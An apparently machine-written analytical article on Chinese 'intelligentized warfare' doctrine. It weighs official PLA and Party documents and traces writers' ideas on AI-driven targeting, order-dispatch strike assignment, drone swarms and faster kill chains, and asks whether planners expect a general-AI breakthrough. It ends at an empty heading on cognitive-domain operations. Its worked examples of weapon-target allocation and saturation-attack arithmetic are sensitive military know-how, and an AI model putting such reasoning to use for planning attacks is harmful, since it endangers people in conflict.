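# Chinese "intelligentized warfare" doctrine and whether it expects decisive gains from general or specialized AI

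## What intelligentized warfare means in official Chinese documents

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争, *zhinenghua zhanzheng*) is the Chinese military's name for the kind of war it expects after the information age. In such a war, artificial intelligence would connect the sensors that find targets, the commanders who make decisions and the weapons that strike. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party and takes orders from the Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. China has been considering the idea since the mid-2010s at the latest, according to the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, and by 2019 the phrase had appeared in a government white paper.

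It is harder to establish which kind of AI Chinese planners have in mind. Planners who expected one very capable general system to decide a war would put their money and talent into building it first, while those who expected to win by fielding thousands of narrower systems would care more about sensors, data, drones and training, and would lose less if a rival made a breakthrough first. Official documents are short and often vague on this point, but they bind the military more tightly than academic writing does.

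### Mechanization, informatization, intelligentization

PLA theorists divide their force's modernization into three stages. Mechanization equips the force with engines, armour, ships and aircraft. Informatization (信息化) connects those machines through networks, similar to the American concept of network-centric warfare. Intelligentization (智能化) builds AI into the whole force.

A coastal missile battery illustrates the difference between mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. A mechanized battery has a launcher, a truck and a radar, and its crew fires at targets the radar detects. Informatization links the battery to satellites and patrol aircraft, so the crew can hit ships beyond its own horizon. With intelligentization, software distinguishes a warship from the tankers and fishing boats around it and proposes which of several batteries should fire. The missiles may also divide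 the targets among themselves in flight.

The theory behind the stages is older than the interest in AI. In the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, the Academy of Military Science, a PLA research institute, reduced war to materials, energy and information. Iida summarizes the argument in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. Mechanized armies win by destroying things and people with materials and energy, while informatized armies use better information to fight efficiently and to paralyse the enemy's chain of command, through cyberattacks and other means. In the next stage, intelligentization, machines do part of the thinking.

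The Chinese term, 智能化, implies less than "intelligentized" may suggest in English, and it doesn't specify how intelligent the machines must be. 智能 is the "smart" in the Chinese word for smartphone, and 化 means "-ization". Civilian planners use the same term for factories. HK01's *十五五規劃綱要草案*, a Hong Kong news site's summary of the draft national plan for 2026–2030, describes manufacturing as moving in a 智能化 and green direction.

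No law or white paper defines intelligentized warfare either, as Toyo Keizai points out. The magazine treats Li Minghai's definition as representative. Li, a senior colonel and professor at the PLA's National Defense University, defines it as an integrated war, based on Internet-of-Things systems, that armies fight with intelligentized weapons and matching tactics on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains (the last meaning what people perceive and believe). Li Shijiang and two co-authors, also from the National Defense University, define it more briefly as a form of war that rests mainly on AI technologies and methods. Both definitions would cover a war that made heavy use of ship-recognition software and drone swarms, and neither sets a level of intelligence that the machines must reach.

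Iida shows that PLA authors also disagree about whether intelligentized war breaks with informatized war or continues it. Li Shijiang's group compares AI to gunpowder and the steam engine, each of which made the main forces of its day obsolete. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, saw continuity instead, with intelligent control getting more out of the mechanized and informatized weapons an army already has. Two instructors at the Army Infantry College called intelligentized war the highest form of informatized war. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering took a position in between, arguing that a war with AI is still an informatized war because AI is a branch of information technology, but that AI might one day change war as much as mechanization or nuclear weapons did, depending on how the technology develops. Iida considers this conditional view the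 closest to common ground in the debate.

### Three kinds of AI and one Chinese term

Specialized (or narrow) AI is built for one task or family of tasks, such as recognizing ships in radar images or steering a drone swarm. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can be adapted to many tasks, though it may not match humans at most of them. A staff officer might use the same model to summarize intelligence reports and draft orders. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks.

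The Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) can mean either a general-purpose model or AGI, because 通用 is an everyday word for "in general use". A translator has to decide from context, and the choice can change whether a Chinese author seems to expect AGI.

*中国军事思想中“智能化战争”概念的兴起* (黄), an unreviewed paper by Huang Kun of Wuhan University on how the concept of intelligentized warfare arose, uses 通用 ambiguously. The paper lists events that ought to make the PLA reconsider its strategy. One is a disruptive military use of commercial technology, such as a "new generation of 通用 AI" that speeds up military decisions by an order of magnitude. If 通用 means general-purpose, the example is a better version of products that companies already sell. If it means general in the AGI sense, Huang appears to be tying a change of national strategy to the arrival of AGI. General-purpose is the more likely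 meaning because the heading is about commercial technology, but "AGI" would also be a valid translation.

English writers can also introduce AGI when no ambiguous term is involved. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) says that the PLA sees AGI as an extension of intelligentization rather than an ethical dilemma. The Chinese article it cites for this is listed in its references as *Reflections and Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence Enabling the Military*, a title that does not include the word "general".

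### Which documents bind the PLA

Foreign reports can present either a colonel's newspaper article or a Central Committee decision as "Chinese doctrine," but the two are very different kinds of evidence.

Directives of the Party and the Central Military Commission are the most authoritative documents. They include the General Secretary's report to each Party Congress, held every five years, the decisions of the Central Committee's plenary sessions (plenums) between congresses, Xi's speeches on military affairs, and the military strategic guidelines (军事战略方针). In the guidelines, the Commission sets the type of war the military must prepare for and its basic form of operations, and training, organization and equipment are supposed to follow. The text of the guidelines is secret, so outsiders reconstruct it from speeches, white papers and commentary. Directives are the best evidence of what the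 leadership has committed itself to, but they seldom mention particular machines.

The State Council Information Office publishes China's defence white papers for readers at home and abroad, so they are good evidence of the wording Beijing has agreed on and is willing to make public, but weaker evidence of its war plans.

Textbooks from the Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University, especially the successive editions of *Science of Military Strategy*, show what the PLA teaches its future commanders. Their contents have passed institutional review but are not binding on units.

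Unsigned editorials in *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, give the institution's line at the time, while signed articles give their authors' views within limits that the editors accept. Lieutenant General He Lei, for example, argued in a signed article in August 2019 that intelligentized war was not far off. The newspaper's article on AGI and war is also signed. Signed articles are the best source on what officers are debating, but they are weak evidence of what the Commission has decided.

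Technical journals rank lowest in authority but are sometimes the most informative about machines, because engineers use them to describe what they are trying to build and where it fails. Wang Li's argument that AI is a continuation of informatization appeared in one such journal, *Science & Technology Review*. A paper on swarm control proves that a laboratory worked on the problem, but it doesn't show whether the PLA will buy the result.

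### The official record from 2019 to 2026

China's 2015 defence white paper did not use the term "intelligentized warfare". It said that war was moving faster toward informatization and based military preparation on "informatized local wars", meaning limited wars fought with networked forces. Xi's report to the 2017 Party Congress then called for faster development of military intelligentization, which 黄 treats as the first official deployment of the idea.

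According to Toyo Keizai, the July 2019 white paper is thought to be the first official document to contain the full phrase "intelligentized warfare". It cautiously describes war as evolving toward informatized warfare, with intelligentized warfare "on the horizon" in Iida's translation, though the Chinese idiom (初现端倪) is closer to "showing its first signs". The paper also lists AI among new military technologies, alongside quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things, without singling it out as the one that would decide wars.

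The strategic guidelines of the same year changed less. The main study of them, published in 2023 by the American scholars Joel Wuthnow and M. Taylor Fravel, has a title that refers to some change, more continuity and "tantalizing hints". According to 黄's account of their findings, the 2019 version differed little from that of 2014. The military was still to prepare to win informatized local wars, mainly through integrated joint operations, in which the services fight as one force. The revision was mainly a political ritual that replaced the label "new situation" with Xi's "new era". The guidelines still apply. A *PLA Daily* editorial of 13 March 2026, reproduced in HK01's *解放軍報：聚力備戰攻堅 開創國防和軍隊現代化新局面*, told the military to implement them in depth. Its passage on combat readiness called for faster integration of combat systems and more use of forces in new domains, but did not mention AI.

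The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* came out a year after the guidelines. The National Defense University published it, as Mayer says. 黄 mistakenly credits the Academy of Military Science, which published the 2013 edition. Both writers describe the 2020 edition as a leap, and Mayer writes that it makes intelligentized warfare the dominant paradigm of future conflict. The passages that 黄 reports support a more modest claim. The book defines "multi-domain integrated joint operations" as the advanced stage of joint operations and lists its features as the leading role of information, the fusion of forces, unified command and control, and coordination across space, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and the cognitive domain. It calls for the navy and other services to bring intelligentized equipment into service as soon as possible. 黄 reads intelligentization in this edition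 as an added dimension of informatization, and the definition supports that reading because it still gives information the leading role. The AGI passages in Mayer's article are his own speculation about where the doctrine could lead.

In October 2020, the Fifth Plenum of the 19th Central Committee adopted a decision calling for the "integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization", the formula that still governs PLA modernization. This wording drops the idea that the PLA must finish one stage before it starts the next, so a unit can receive new vehicles, data links and AI software in the same decade. The plenum also set 2027, the hundredth anniversary of the PLA's founding, as the date for a "centenary goal" whose content the Party has never fully published.

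Xi's report to the 20th Party Congress in October 2022 kept the formula. It told the military to study the characteristics and laws of "informatized and intelligentized war" and to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. If the report favours any technology, it is drones and networks.

China's legislature approved the national plan for 2026–2030, the 15th Five-Year Plan, on 12 March 2026. HK01's *新華社發布《十五五規劃綱要》全18篇62章 全文睇清* reproduces its table of contents, which lists 18 parts and 62 chapters. Part 15 covers the armed forces in two chapters, one on the quality and efficiency of military modernization and one on the "integrated national strategic system", the Party's term for joining civilian and military resources. Neither heading mentions AI, though the text of the chapters might. The civilian chapters explicitly extend the AI Plus programme for spreading AI through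 the economy.

In October, *PLA Daily* explained the military part of the new plan in *“决定性进展”的关键一程* ("the key leg of 'decisive progress'"; 曹, 周 and 孙, 2026). The article puts Party control first and quality second. As a warning, it cites the American M10 Booker, a light tank that was meant to weigh at most 35 tonnes but ended at 42, while its range fell from 480 to 305 kilometres. The US Army retired the first 24 after a year. The article also recalls that in the early 1950s, when the PLA was copying Soviet methods, some officers stressed military technology at the expense of political work until the Party corrected them. It concludes that under the new plan the force must not fixate on big projects and big equipment, an odd message if readers are meant to expect a technology to decide wars.

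The phrase "decisive progress" appears often in current Chinese military documents. It refers to progress by 2030 toward "basically realizing" the modernization of national defence and the armed forces, a goal with a 2035 deadline, and not to gains from any technology.

Xi gave the most direct official statement on military AI in this sequence on 30 July 2026, at a Politburo study session on military modernization where an officer of the Commission's strategic planning office lectured. He called for more military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and further development of the network information system, in order "to gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's English report, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). The Chinese report, 新华社's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), has 逐步构建智能化军事体系,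 which includes "gradually" (逐步) and uses the same adjective, 智能化, as PLA theorists. The Reuters story published in The Straits Times as *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* omits "gradually".

Xinhua's follow-up commentary, *高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), repeated Xi's sentence on the intelligent military system and added that "system" operations (体系作战), in which whole networks of forces fight each other, will be the main form of future war. On this point, the official report of Xi's remarks contains only his instruction to integrate combat capabilities into a system, so the claim about future war has only the authority of a commentary. Both texts call for making the whole military system intelligent, and the means Xi listed are unmanned equipment and networks.

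The communiqué of the Party plenum of 26–29 October 2026 contains nothing new on AI in war. The plenum dealt with Party discipline, and the communiqué, as printed in Singapore's 联合早报 (*中共五中全会闭幕发布公报 增选张升民为中央政治局委员*), lists military modernization as one of many items in the Politburo's work over the past year. The next scheduled occasion for new wording at the highest level is the 21st Party Congress, which Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026) places in the second half of 2027, the PLA's centenary year.

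On the three points that bear most on the AGI question, the documents compare as follows.

| Document | AGI | One decisive technology | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence white paper, 2019 | No | No; AI is one of five | None for intelligentized war |
| Strategic guidelines, 2019 (secret text) | None in public accounts | None in public accounts | None in public accounts |
| *Science of Military Strategy*, 2020 | None in the passages that Mayer and 黄 report | None in those passages; information leads | "As soon as possible" for new equipment |
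| Plenum, October 2020 | No | No | 2027, for the centenary goal |
| Party Congress report, 2022 | No | No | Centenary goal and 2035, for modernization as a whole |
| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | None in the military headings | None in the military headings | Centenary goal "on schedule" |
| Xi at the Politburo, July 2026 | No | No | Centenary goal; the intelligent system "gradually" |
| Plenum, October 2026 | None in its line on military modernization | None in that line | None in that line |

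### Why the textbooks run ahead

黄 attributes the gap between the 2020 textbook and the 2019 guidelines to the different consequences of being wrong. A scholar who overrates intelligentized warfare can correct himself in his next article. The Commission cannot correct a strategic guideline that easily, because budgets, unit structures and years of training depend on it. So the academies produce many concepts at little risk, the arms makers and services try some of them out, and the leadership writes into strategy only those that have been shown to work. This account is better than the explanation foreign readers often give, which sets radical professors against conservative generals.

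The drafting process has a similar effect. According to 黄, the Commission's Joint Staff Department leads the work, the academies supply research, and the services and regional commands comment through several rounds. By then the debate is mostly about how to word an item rather than whether to include it. Describing the same technology with "actively participate" or "keep watching" can commit the force to quite different spending. The white paper's "first signs" similarly acknowledges that intelligentized war exists while making it seem less urgent.

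The PLA mainly prepares for a war over Taiwan, so it judges every new concept by its use in that war. AI-assisted target recognition and coordinated drones meet this standard easily, while fully autonomous swarms and ideas that would require rebuilding the whole force have to wait. This favours specialized systems that can be used early, whatever the theorists think of AGI. 黄 also points to resistance from the ground forces, whose role shrinks in most depictions of unmanned war, though the numerical scores behind this point come from coding public articles and are weak evidence.

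The paper finds the same pattern in three earlier changes of strategy. PLA scholars began to argue for preparing for local wars after the 1979 border war with Vietnam, but the guidelines changed only in 1985, when Deng Xiaoping overrode the army and cut a million troops. The Gulf War of 1991 led to new guidelines in January 1993. The wars in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq together prepared the way for the turn to informatized war in 2004. According to the paper, the war in Ukraine has not had the same effect because drones and AI there have strengthened conventional firepower without replacing it, and because jamming has exposed their weaknesses as well as their uses.

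Some of this history fits the theory only loosely. The paper puts the scholars' lead at two to six years in each case, but by its own dates the Academy of Military Science began studying the Gulf War in March 1991 and the new guidelines arrived less than two years later. Both were responding to the same war, so this case does not show a textbook leading strategy. The claim that strategy has given no substantive response on intelligentization since about 2020 holds for the guidelines, as far as outsiders can tell, but it is hard to maintain for Xi's own directives, since the 2022 report and the July 2026 speech both use the theorists' vocabulary. Secrecy may account for part of the remaining gap, because outsiders can buy the textbook but can only infer what the guidelines say.

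## How PLA writers expect algorithms to win battles

Xi has called for an "intelligent military system", but published accounts of his remarks don't explain how it would beat an enemy. PLA officers and engineers offer explanations in newspaper articles and technical journals, and most begin with speed.

PLA writers use two American ideas to describe speed. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The OODA loop, devised by US Air Force colonel John Boyd, is the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that each side tries to complete first. A side that keeps finishing first forces the other to respond to a situation that has already changed.

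Algorithmic advantage applies this idea to software. A force has it when better algorithms, data and computing let it sense, decide and adapt faster and better than its enemy. Li Minghai of the National Defense University made an early case for it in a January 2019 *PLA Daily* article (main passages translated in The Washington Times, 2019). Li expected war to move from "systems confrontation" to "algorithms competition". Better algorithms would turn masses of data into intelligence before the data went stale and predict how a battle would develop, so a commander could choose the best method in advance. Li called the result "prevailing before battle starts".

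A contributor to PLA Daily (2021) supported the emphasis on speed by listing how long the loop took in past wars: about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003, with drones over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 finding and striking targets almost in real time. Hardly any of these gains came from AI, although the list makes AI look like the next step in a long trend. Satellites, data links and precision weapons produced most of the gains, and the drones in Nagorno-Karabakh were fast because each carried both a camera and a missile. The figures also probably measure different things. Three days is roughly how long American planners needed to prepare a day's air strikes in 1991, while ten minutes is the time to hit a single fleeting target.

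### From sensor to strike

Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, described the expected sequence in a 2026 issue of *China Military Science*. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Internetua, 2026), a Ukrainian news report apparently taken from Bloomberg, summarizes his article. Zhu thinks the PLA should gather and analyse huge amounts of combat data so that commanders see the situation in real time. Algorithms should then produce the best plans, and AI should automate decisions as events unfold.

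The sequence begins with fusing sensor data. Radar may show a ship's position but not its identity. A radio intercept may identify the ship but give only a rough bearing, and a satellite photograph may show its shape but be forty minutes old. Fusion software works out which reports belong to the same ship, projects the old position forward along the ship's course and estimates how likely the match is to be correct. In March 2021, a contributor to PLA Daily expected large numbers of different unmanned scouts to fill the blind spots of existing reconnaissance. The contributor also expected algorithms to sort the scouts' reports together with open-source material from the internet and predict where targets would go next. The contributor's example was the American hunt for Osama bin Laden in 2011, which is a weak one because public American accounts mostly credit years of work tracing his courier.

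The next task is recognizing targets. The best survey of PLA engineers' work on it is *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed more than 100 articles for the American research organization RAND. The engineers train software to detect radar jamming, identify an enemy radar's operating mode, recognize flight patterns and sharpen underwater images. Four researchers at the Air Force Engineering University studied how to predict an approaching drone's mission, because a defender who can tell a decoy from an attack drone can save missiles. Each of these systems is specialized and learns from its own kind of data.

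Those data are hard to get. Underwater sensors have short range and few recordings exist, while complex air combat is so rare that there are almost no real examples. PLA researchers propose to collect more data in exercises, generate synthetic data and design models that can learn from small samples. A system trained on synthetic data may do well against the simulator that produced the data but badly against an enemy who behaves differently.

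### Orders and dispatch

Planners traditionally assign targets to particular aircraft or batteries in advance. In *PLA Daily* in January 2025, Gao Kai and Chen Liang, of an air-defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, proposed a different method called "order-dispatch" (订单派单), a term from Chinese ride-hailing and delivery apps.

In the passage that Wang and colleagues translate, the command system publishes a list of targets that changes in real time, much as a ride-hailing app lists passengers, without deciding beforehand which platform will strike. Decision-support software then compares the capabilities and likely damage of each available weapon, assigns the strike, connects the firing units of different services and closes the kill chain "autonomously".

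Suppose a commander has two missiles, each with a 70 per cent chance of sinking whatever it is fired at, and two targets, a carrier worth 10 points and a destroyer worth 4. Firing both missiles at the carrier gives a 91 per cent chance of sinking it, or 9.1 expected points. Firing one at each gives 7 plus 2.8, or 9.8, so the software splits them. With twenty weapons and ten targets there are 10^20 possible assignments, far too many for a staff to compare by hand. Specialized software does this calculation well, but somebody has to judge what matters in this war and set the point values accordingly.

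Chinese engineers have been working on this calculation for some time. *面向OODA作战流程的防空火力网端对端智能构建算法* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score, to lay out an air-defence fire network. In the same large simulated battle, it produced plans faster and at lower operational cost than programs that followed fixed rules or rules of thumb. This is good evidence that learning algorithms can take over this kind of matching, at least in scenarios their designers built.

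Norinco, a Chinese state arms maker, already sells something close to order-dispatch. According to Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025), its Intelligent Precision Strike System sent out drones during a PLA exercise, used their live data to model the battlefield and track targets, devised strike plans, distributed firing information and carried out follow-up strikes. This account leaves open how well the system would work against enemy jamming and deception.

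Engineers at a Shanghai institute want to go further and replace the chain with a web, in which any sensor can pass a target to any suitable weapon. The links in a chain are fixed, so losing one radar can disable the launchers that depend on it. Ruan Kaizhi and colleagues (2024), in *未来智能杀伤网构想*, expect commanders of such a web to regroup their forces much faster. But the web would depend on communications. Zhou Xiaoli of the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), quoted by Wang and colleagues, calls the battlefield information network "the foundation for constructing the kill chain". PLA journals publish a good deal of work on bandwidth, delay and jamming, which suggests that engineers have not solved these problems.

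### Swarms

Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District expects the matching to extend to large groups of cheap machines. In a May 2024 *PLA Daily* article that the RAND study quotes, Zeng describes vehicles, drones and underwater craft that get their tasks from a shared decision system. They combine by themselves, slip through defences and launch a saturation attack, striking from many directions at once.

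A saturation attack sends more drones than the defender can shoot down. If 60 drones attack a ship with 40 interceptors, 20 will get through even if every interceptor hits, and if the drones are cheap the attacker can afford to lose the other 40. AI matters because 60 drones would otherwise need 60 pilots and 60 radio links that an enemy could jam. Swarm software has to plan paths, avoid collisions, hold a formation and share out targets. PLA researchers also study event-triggered control, in which a drone transmits only when something important has changed, so an enemy has less traffic to detect or disrupt.

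None of this requires a machine that can, in Zeng's words, "see, understand, learn, and think". Swarm software can coordinate hundreds of drones without understanding the war. Even this narrower kind of AI wasn't ready when a contributor to PLA Daily (2023) admitted that unmanned platforms had little intelligence or autonomy, were too weak for fast and heavily contested battle, and often followed technical standards that didn't fit the crewed aircraft and vehicles beside them. The PLA's swarm trials have advanced since then, but Wang and colleagues note that most drones in Ukraine still have a human operator and don't coordinate with each other.

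### Three shifts in how a force fights

The fullest recent account of how these pieces would fit together is *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* ("Grasping the features of combat systems' intelligentized evolution"), a signed article by Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng, published in *PLA Daily* on 12 November 2026. It argues that a force changes when new technology, competition between states and commanders' practical needs push in the same direction, and rejects the idea that change comes through a "linear breakthrough" in technology.

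PLA writers expect a force's capability to evolve during a war, whereas in the past it was largely fixed before the fighting began. Data collection, algorithm updates and testing in simulation would run continuously, "offline" in peacetime and "online" in war. If an enemy began to cover its launchers with a new kind of netting, for example, drones would record the launchers they had missed, and analysts would label the images. Engineers would then retrain the recognition software and test it in simulation, and units would receive the new version, perhaps the next morning. They conclude that no preset advantage lasts, and that the longer a war goes on, the stronger the strong become and the weaker the weak.

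These two claims are compatible, because a fixed stock of good software loses its value as the enemy adapts to it, while an ability to improve faster than the enemy gains value with every round of adaptation. But Beijing would want to finish a war over Taiwan quickly, before many rounds had passed. Most of the advantage would then have to come from the PLA's peacetime data, which may be poor. According to a summary by the Ukrainian agency Unian, Lim (2026) argues in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that officers who fear punishment may overstate their units' readiness. AI that learns from their reports would then repeat the exaggeration and make it look like an automated finding.

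Their second change moves command from central control to rules. In a traditional hierarchy, information goes up and orders come down one level at a time. Sheng and the co-authors want commanders to focus on designing rules of engagement, limits of authority and methods of coordination, and then let many "micro-decision centres" act within them. A commander might allow any battery in a given area to fire at a launcher whose radar is on, with no more than two missiles per target and never near a hospital. The batteries would then act in seconds, and could keep fighting if the enemy destroyed headquarters. Their software would have to recognize the conditions in the rule, which specialized systems can often do. Situations the commander did not foresee are harder, because the battery must either stop and ask or apply a rule that no longer makes sense.

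The relationship between people and machines also changes, from human control to what the article calls human-machine symbiosis. Machines take on sensing, data processing and dangerous missions, while people concentrate on strategy, risk and ethics. A person would at first be in the loop, approving each machine action, and then on the loop, supervising and able to intervene. The authors allow that people might "eventually" be out of the loop, but would still have them write the rules and make the final ruling.

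### Three stages and the AI they would need

Sheng and colleagues divide the development of such a force into stages but give no dates. They never mention AGI or name the kind of AI each stage requires, so readers have to infer it from the tasks the paper describes.

In the enabling stage, the PLA adds AI to individual links of its existing system without changing the system's structure. Recognition software helps intelligence officers and planning software helps staffs, while the force gathers data and learns how far to trust its machines. Specialized systems, many of which already exist, are enough for this. A general-purpose language model could help with reports and orders, but this stage doesn't require one.

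Restructuring begins when the PLA uses AI so widely that it is no longer optional. Headquarters lose layers, units from different services form temporary groups, and some systems act partly on their own. Getting hundreds of programs to share data, formats and authority is harder at this stage than making any one of them intelligent. General-purpose models might help connect these programs and let officers query them in ordinary language. A force could go through this stage without AGI, because people would still set its aims and resolve conflicts between systems.

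It is unclear what kind of AI the stage of autonomous evolution would require. The article predicts that the whole combat system will perceive, decide, coordinate and improve itself. That could mean a swarm that retunes its radios when an enemy changes its jamming, which specialized learning software could do, or a theatre-wide system that notices a change in enemy strategy and invents a suitable response, which would need something much closer to AGI. The article gives some support to the more modest reading, because it describes this stage as a balance between autonomy and control, insists that it isn't simply "unmanned", and asks for more human rules and supervision as autonomy grows. The tasks at which it says current AI matches or exceeds humans are image recognition, path planning and generating plans.

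### A worked loop

How much of the promised speed existing AI can provide depends on how long each part of the loop takes. Suppose a missile unit needs 20 minutes to deal with a target, spending 12 on finding and classifying it, 5 on deciding what to do and 3 on acting, which includes launch and flight.

| Case | Find and classify (min) | Decide (min) | Act (min) | Whole loop (min) | Targets per hour if steps overlap |
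|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12 | 5 | 3 | 20 | 5 |
| Finding ten times faster | 1.2 | 5 | 3 | 9.2 | 12 |
| Deciding ten times faster as well | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3 | 4.7 | 20 |
| Finding and deciding take no time | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 20 |

The last column assumes that the sensors look for the next target while the commander considers the previous one, so the slowest step sets the pace. Without AI, that step is finding targets. With better recognition software, the unit could find 50 targets an hour, but its commander can decide on only 12, so targets pile up awaiting a decision. This is why interest in automating recognition leads so quickly to interest in automating decisions. With faster decisions as well, the unit can hit at most 20 targets an hour, because each still takes 3 minutes to strike.

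Wang and colleagues argue that AI can handle some steps better than others. Existing machine learning suits observation and orientation, such as identifying and classifying possible targets. Tactical decisions may require a robust world model, an internal picture of physics, cause and effect, and the risks of acting that would let a system predict the results of its choices. Existing systems lack one, so automating these decisions will probably take "a step change in the quality of AI".

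In the example, existing AI would save 10.8 of the 15.3 minutes that the two improvements save together. A target that moves every ten minutes would escape the original unit but not one with fast recognition alone. This result depends on the invented division of time, however. If finding took 5 minutes and deciding took 12, the same improvement in finding would cut the loop only from 20 minutes to 15.5, and the PLA would have good reason to want the better AI.

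RAND's boundary also divides the deciding step. Some of those 5 minutes are spent comparing weapons, which order-dispatch software can do, and the rest judging whether the target is real, whether it is worth a missile and what the enemy will do next. If the comparison takes 3 minutes and the judgement 2, making only the comparison ten times faster cuts the loop to 6.5 minutes without any step change. The RAND researchers concede part of this when they write that many targeting decisions are clear enough for existing systems.

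A test at NUDT supports this. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, a Romanian report that relays the *South China Morning Post*, describes a decision aid built on large language models. In a simulated beach landing against five officers with an average of 12 years' service, it let the command team work 43 per cent faster, and it recalled vital data with over 90 per cent accuracy under jamming. If it cut the 5 minutes of deciding by 43 per cent, the loop with fast recognition would fall to about 7 minutes. But the system mainly tells commanders which crucial information they lack, such as where the enemy's reserves have gone, so it speeds up their judgement without replacing it. It also has a "cold start" problem, because it has little data on a new commander with no record of past decisions. The sample was small, with only five officers in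 one simulation.

The test supports RAND's view on the hardest decisions and shows that AI can considerably speed up the work that comes before them. RAND made its judgement in late 2025, and newer models may already have changed which decisions AI can handle. PLA writers divide the work between algorithms and people in much the same way. In December 2026 a contributor to *PLA Daily*, in *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战*, credited algorithms with fast calculation, pattern recognition and handling masses of information, and people with understanding complex situations, judging values and bearing final responsibility.

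The 3 minutes of acting can be shortened by other means, such as faster missiles, drones already circling near the target, or launchers closer to the front. This is consistent with Zhu's article, in which he asks for breakthroughs in hypersonic weapons, anti-ship ballistic missiles and unmanned systems as well as for more AI. A fast loop also uses up missiles quickly. At 20 targets an hour, the unit would need at least 480 a day. Tang Xueqin and co-authors from the PLA's logistics engineering university, whom the RAND study cites, call the speed of supply a critical bottleneck for rapid large-scale strikes.

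This is still largely theory. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of faster OODA loops and cooperating machines in the PLA publications they read, and no reports of concrete results. However, NUDT's simulation and Norinco's exercise suggest that some practical work exists.

### One breakthrough or a lead that has to be renewed

There is a serious case that the PLA expects a single decisive breakthrough, based on RAND's boundary between recognition and hard decisions. Every advanced military can buy or develop recognition software, so the gains from it may cancel out. If hard decisions require a much better AI, the first side to have one could complete a loop in 4.7 minutes while its enemy took 9.2, giving it nearly two cycles for each of the enemy's. If, as claimed, the strong grow stronger as a war continues, that early lead would be very hard to reverse.

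Li Minghai wrote in 2019 that unmanned aircraft would rapidly defeat all advanced fighters, that quantum computing would speed AI up exponentially, and that large clusters of robots might exceed the power of a nuclear explosion. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wrote in 2025 of creating "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries". Chinascope's *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare* summarizes a January 2026 *PLA Daily* article that calls for planners to anticipate disruptive technologies and to treat data, algorithms, networks and intelligence as decisive factors in combat.

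But these passages rarely credit the gain to a single technology. Li's 2019 article lists several. Sheng and colleagues expect a qualitative change at a "critical point" in how widely the PLA uses AI, and they don't mention a new kind of model. In Internetua's summary, Zhu's promise of fairly large strategic advantages for a fairly small investment directly follows the passage about hypersonic weapons, ballistic missiles and unmanned systems, so it may not refer to a breakthrough, though it sounds like it does.

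The case for an accumulated lead is that AI improves many parts of warfare at once. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020), Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, two civilian scholars in Beijing, describe current AI as a set of separate applications of neural networks, essentially tools for processing data. These make individual weapons better and unmanned ones cheaper, allow looser and sturdier networks of forces, and speed up the OODA loop. In their view, these improvements add up to an informatized war with smarter units, and they strengthen great powers' conventional deterrence while leaving the nuclear balance intact. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, three Georgetown University researchers who studied PLA purchases similarly believe that Beijing is experimenting with what is available and betting that small gains will add up.

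An enemy can also attack this kind of lead. A contributor to PLA Daily (2020) warned that intruding into and sabotaging an opponent's systems is normal in war, and that algorithms built on big data are fragile when someone poisons the data. The same writer described the competition as a prisoner's dilemma in which no great power dares to fall behind, even while the technology is unreliable. Sheng and colleagues add that the technology has fairly low barriers to entry and spreads through many channels, and that one corrupted node could set off a collapse across a tightly connected force. They want to answer enemy AI with better AI, which assumes the enemy can still compete.

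On this evidence, PLA writers probably expect an accumulated lead rather than a single breakthrough. The engineering papers, Sheng's theory of continual updating and most of the generals' proposals fit that reading, while the case for a breakthrough rests on a few ambitious sentences and a third stage that nobody has dated. The writers' expectation could still prove wrong. A very capable general system might write recognition software, design simulations and test updates much faster than human engineers, and a single breakthrough would then determine how quickly a force accumulates everything else. Sheng and the co-authors don't consider that possibility. Even such a system would need recordings of the enemy's radars, ships and submarines, which the PLA would have to collect.

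## Cognitive-domain operations and the part AI plays in them

Cognitive-domain operations (认知域作战), one part of intelligentized warfare, aim to change what enemy leaders, troops or publics perceive, believe and decide. They can draw on what people write, film and share in public, whereas recordings of enemy submarines are scarce. In Internetua's summary, Zhu Xiaoqian calls cognitive warfare the basis of advanced combat capability.

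### What PLA writers mean by the cognitive domain

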